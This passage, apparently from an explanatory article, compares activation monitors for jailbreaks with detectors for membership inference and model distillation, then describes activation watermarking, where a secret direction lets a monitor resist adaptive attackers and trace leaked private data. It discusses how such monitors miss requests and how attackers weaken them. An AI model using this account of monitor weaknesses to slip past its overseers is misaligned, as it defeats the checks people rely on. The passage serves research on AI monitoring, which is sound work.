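A language model can check these alarms because the evidence is usually in the prompt. Someone who wants malware generally has to ask for it, however elaborate the disguise. In membership inference, by contrast, the attacker submits a patient's scan, and nothing in the scan shows why. Similarly, a company copying a model may send thousands of ordinary maths questions.

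As Gao pointed out, activations contain nothing about the user beyond the input, so they can't reveal the user's purpose. More training data or another language model wouldn't help to identify it. A high detection rate for jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that membership inference or distillation can be detected.

Privacy detectors won't necessarily detect jailbreaks. FDINet and the HiddenLayer method flag inputs that differ from legitimate ones, but a request for help with a cyberattack can closely resemble ordinary programming work. A memorisation probe detects recalled text, which a harmful answer doesn't have to contain. NeuroFilter's directions changed even between two privacy settings, so there's little reason to expect them to detect malware requests.

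The difference between the two groups isn't absolute. Fomin's probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught only 43% of the openly harmful requests in HarmBench when that whole dataset was new to it, so a forbidden subject doesn't guarantee detection. Some misuse also depends on facts outside the prompt. The same request to find security flaws in a program might come from its owner or from someone planning to break into it, and the activations would be identical. A misuse monitor can't distinguish these cases, which is the same problem a detector for membership inference has.

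### Hiding a secret signal in the activations

Adaptive attackers can weaken activation monitors, and the techniques in the Gemini work do not significantly reduce these attackers' success. *Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the monitor depend on a secret the attacker doesn't have.

An ordinary probe searches for a direction that already separates harmful activations from harmless ones. In activation watermarking, the operator instead picks a random direction, keeps it secret and trains the model to use it. The monitor measures the cosine similarity *c* between each activation and the secret direction.

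Training raises *c* when the model writes harmful text and lowers it when the text is harmless. It also penalises changes in the model's predictions, so that its answers stay much the same. In use, the monitor averages *c* over the answer and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold.

Keeping the monitor's direction secret is useful because activations have so many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so an attacker who learned to avoid one would know almost nothing about another. Aremu and colleagues report that their method outperformed separate guard models by up to 52% against attackers who knew how the monitor worked but not its secret direction.

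They also apply the idea to private information. They train a model on invented entities, such as people with home addresses, and give each entity its own secret direction. When the model reveals an entity's private information, the model's activations should align with that entity's direction, so the operator can tell whose information is leaking. Because the monitor doesn't compare the answer with a stored text, it might also detect a translated or reworded leak that an exact-match filter would miss.

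The signal appears while the model is writing, so the warning comes later than Sentinel's, and part of the secret may already have reached the user. The operator must also be able to retrain the model and have a list of secrets with training examples for each. This seems feasible for a few trade secrets, but much harder for millions of customer records. The method wouldn't detect someone who submits an ordinary scan to test whether it was in the training data.
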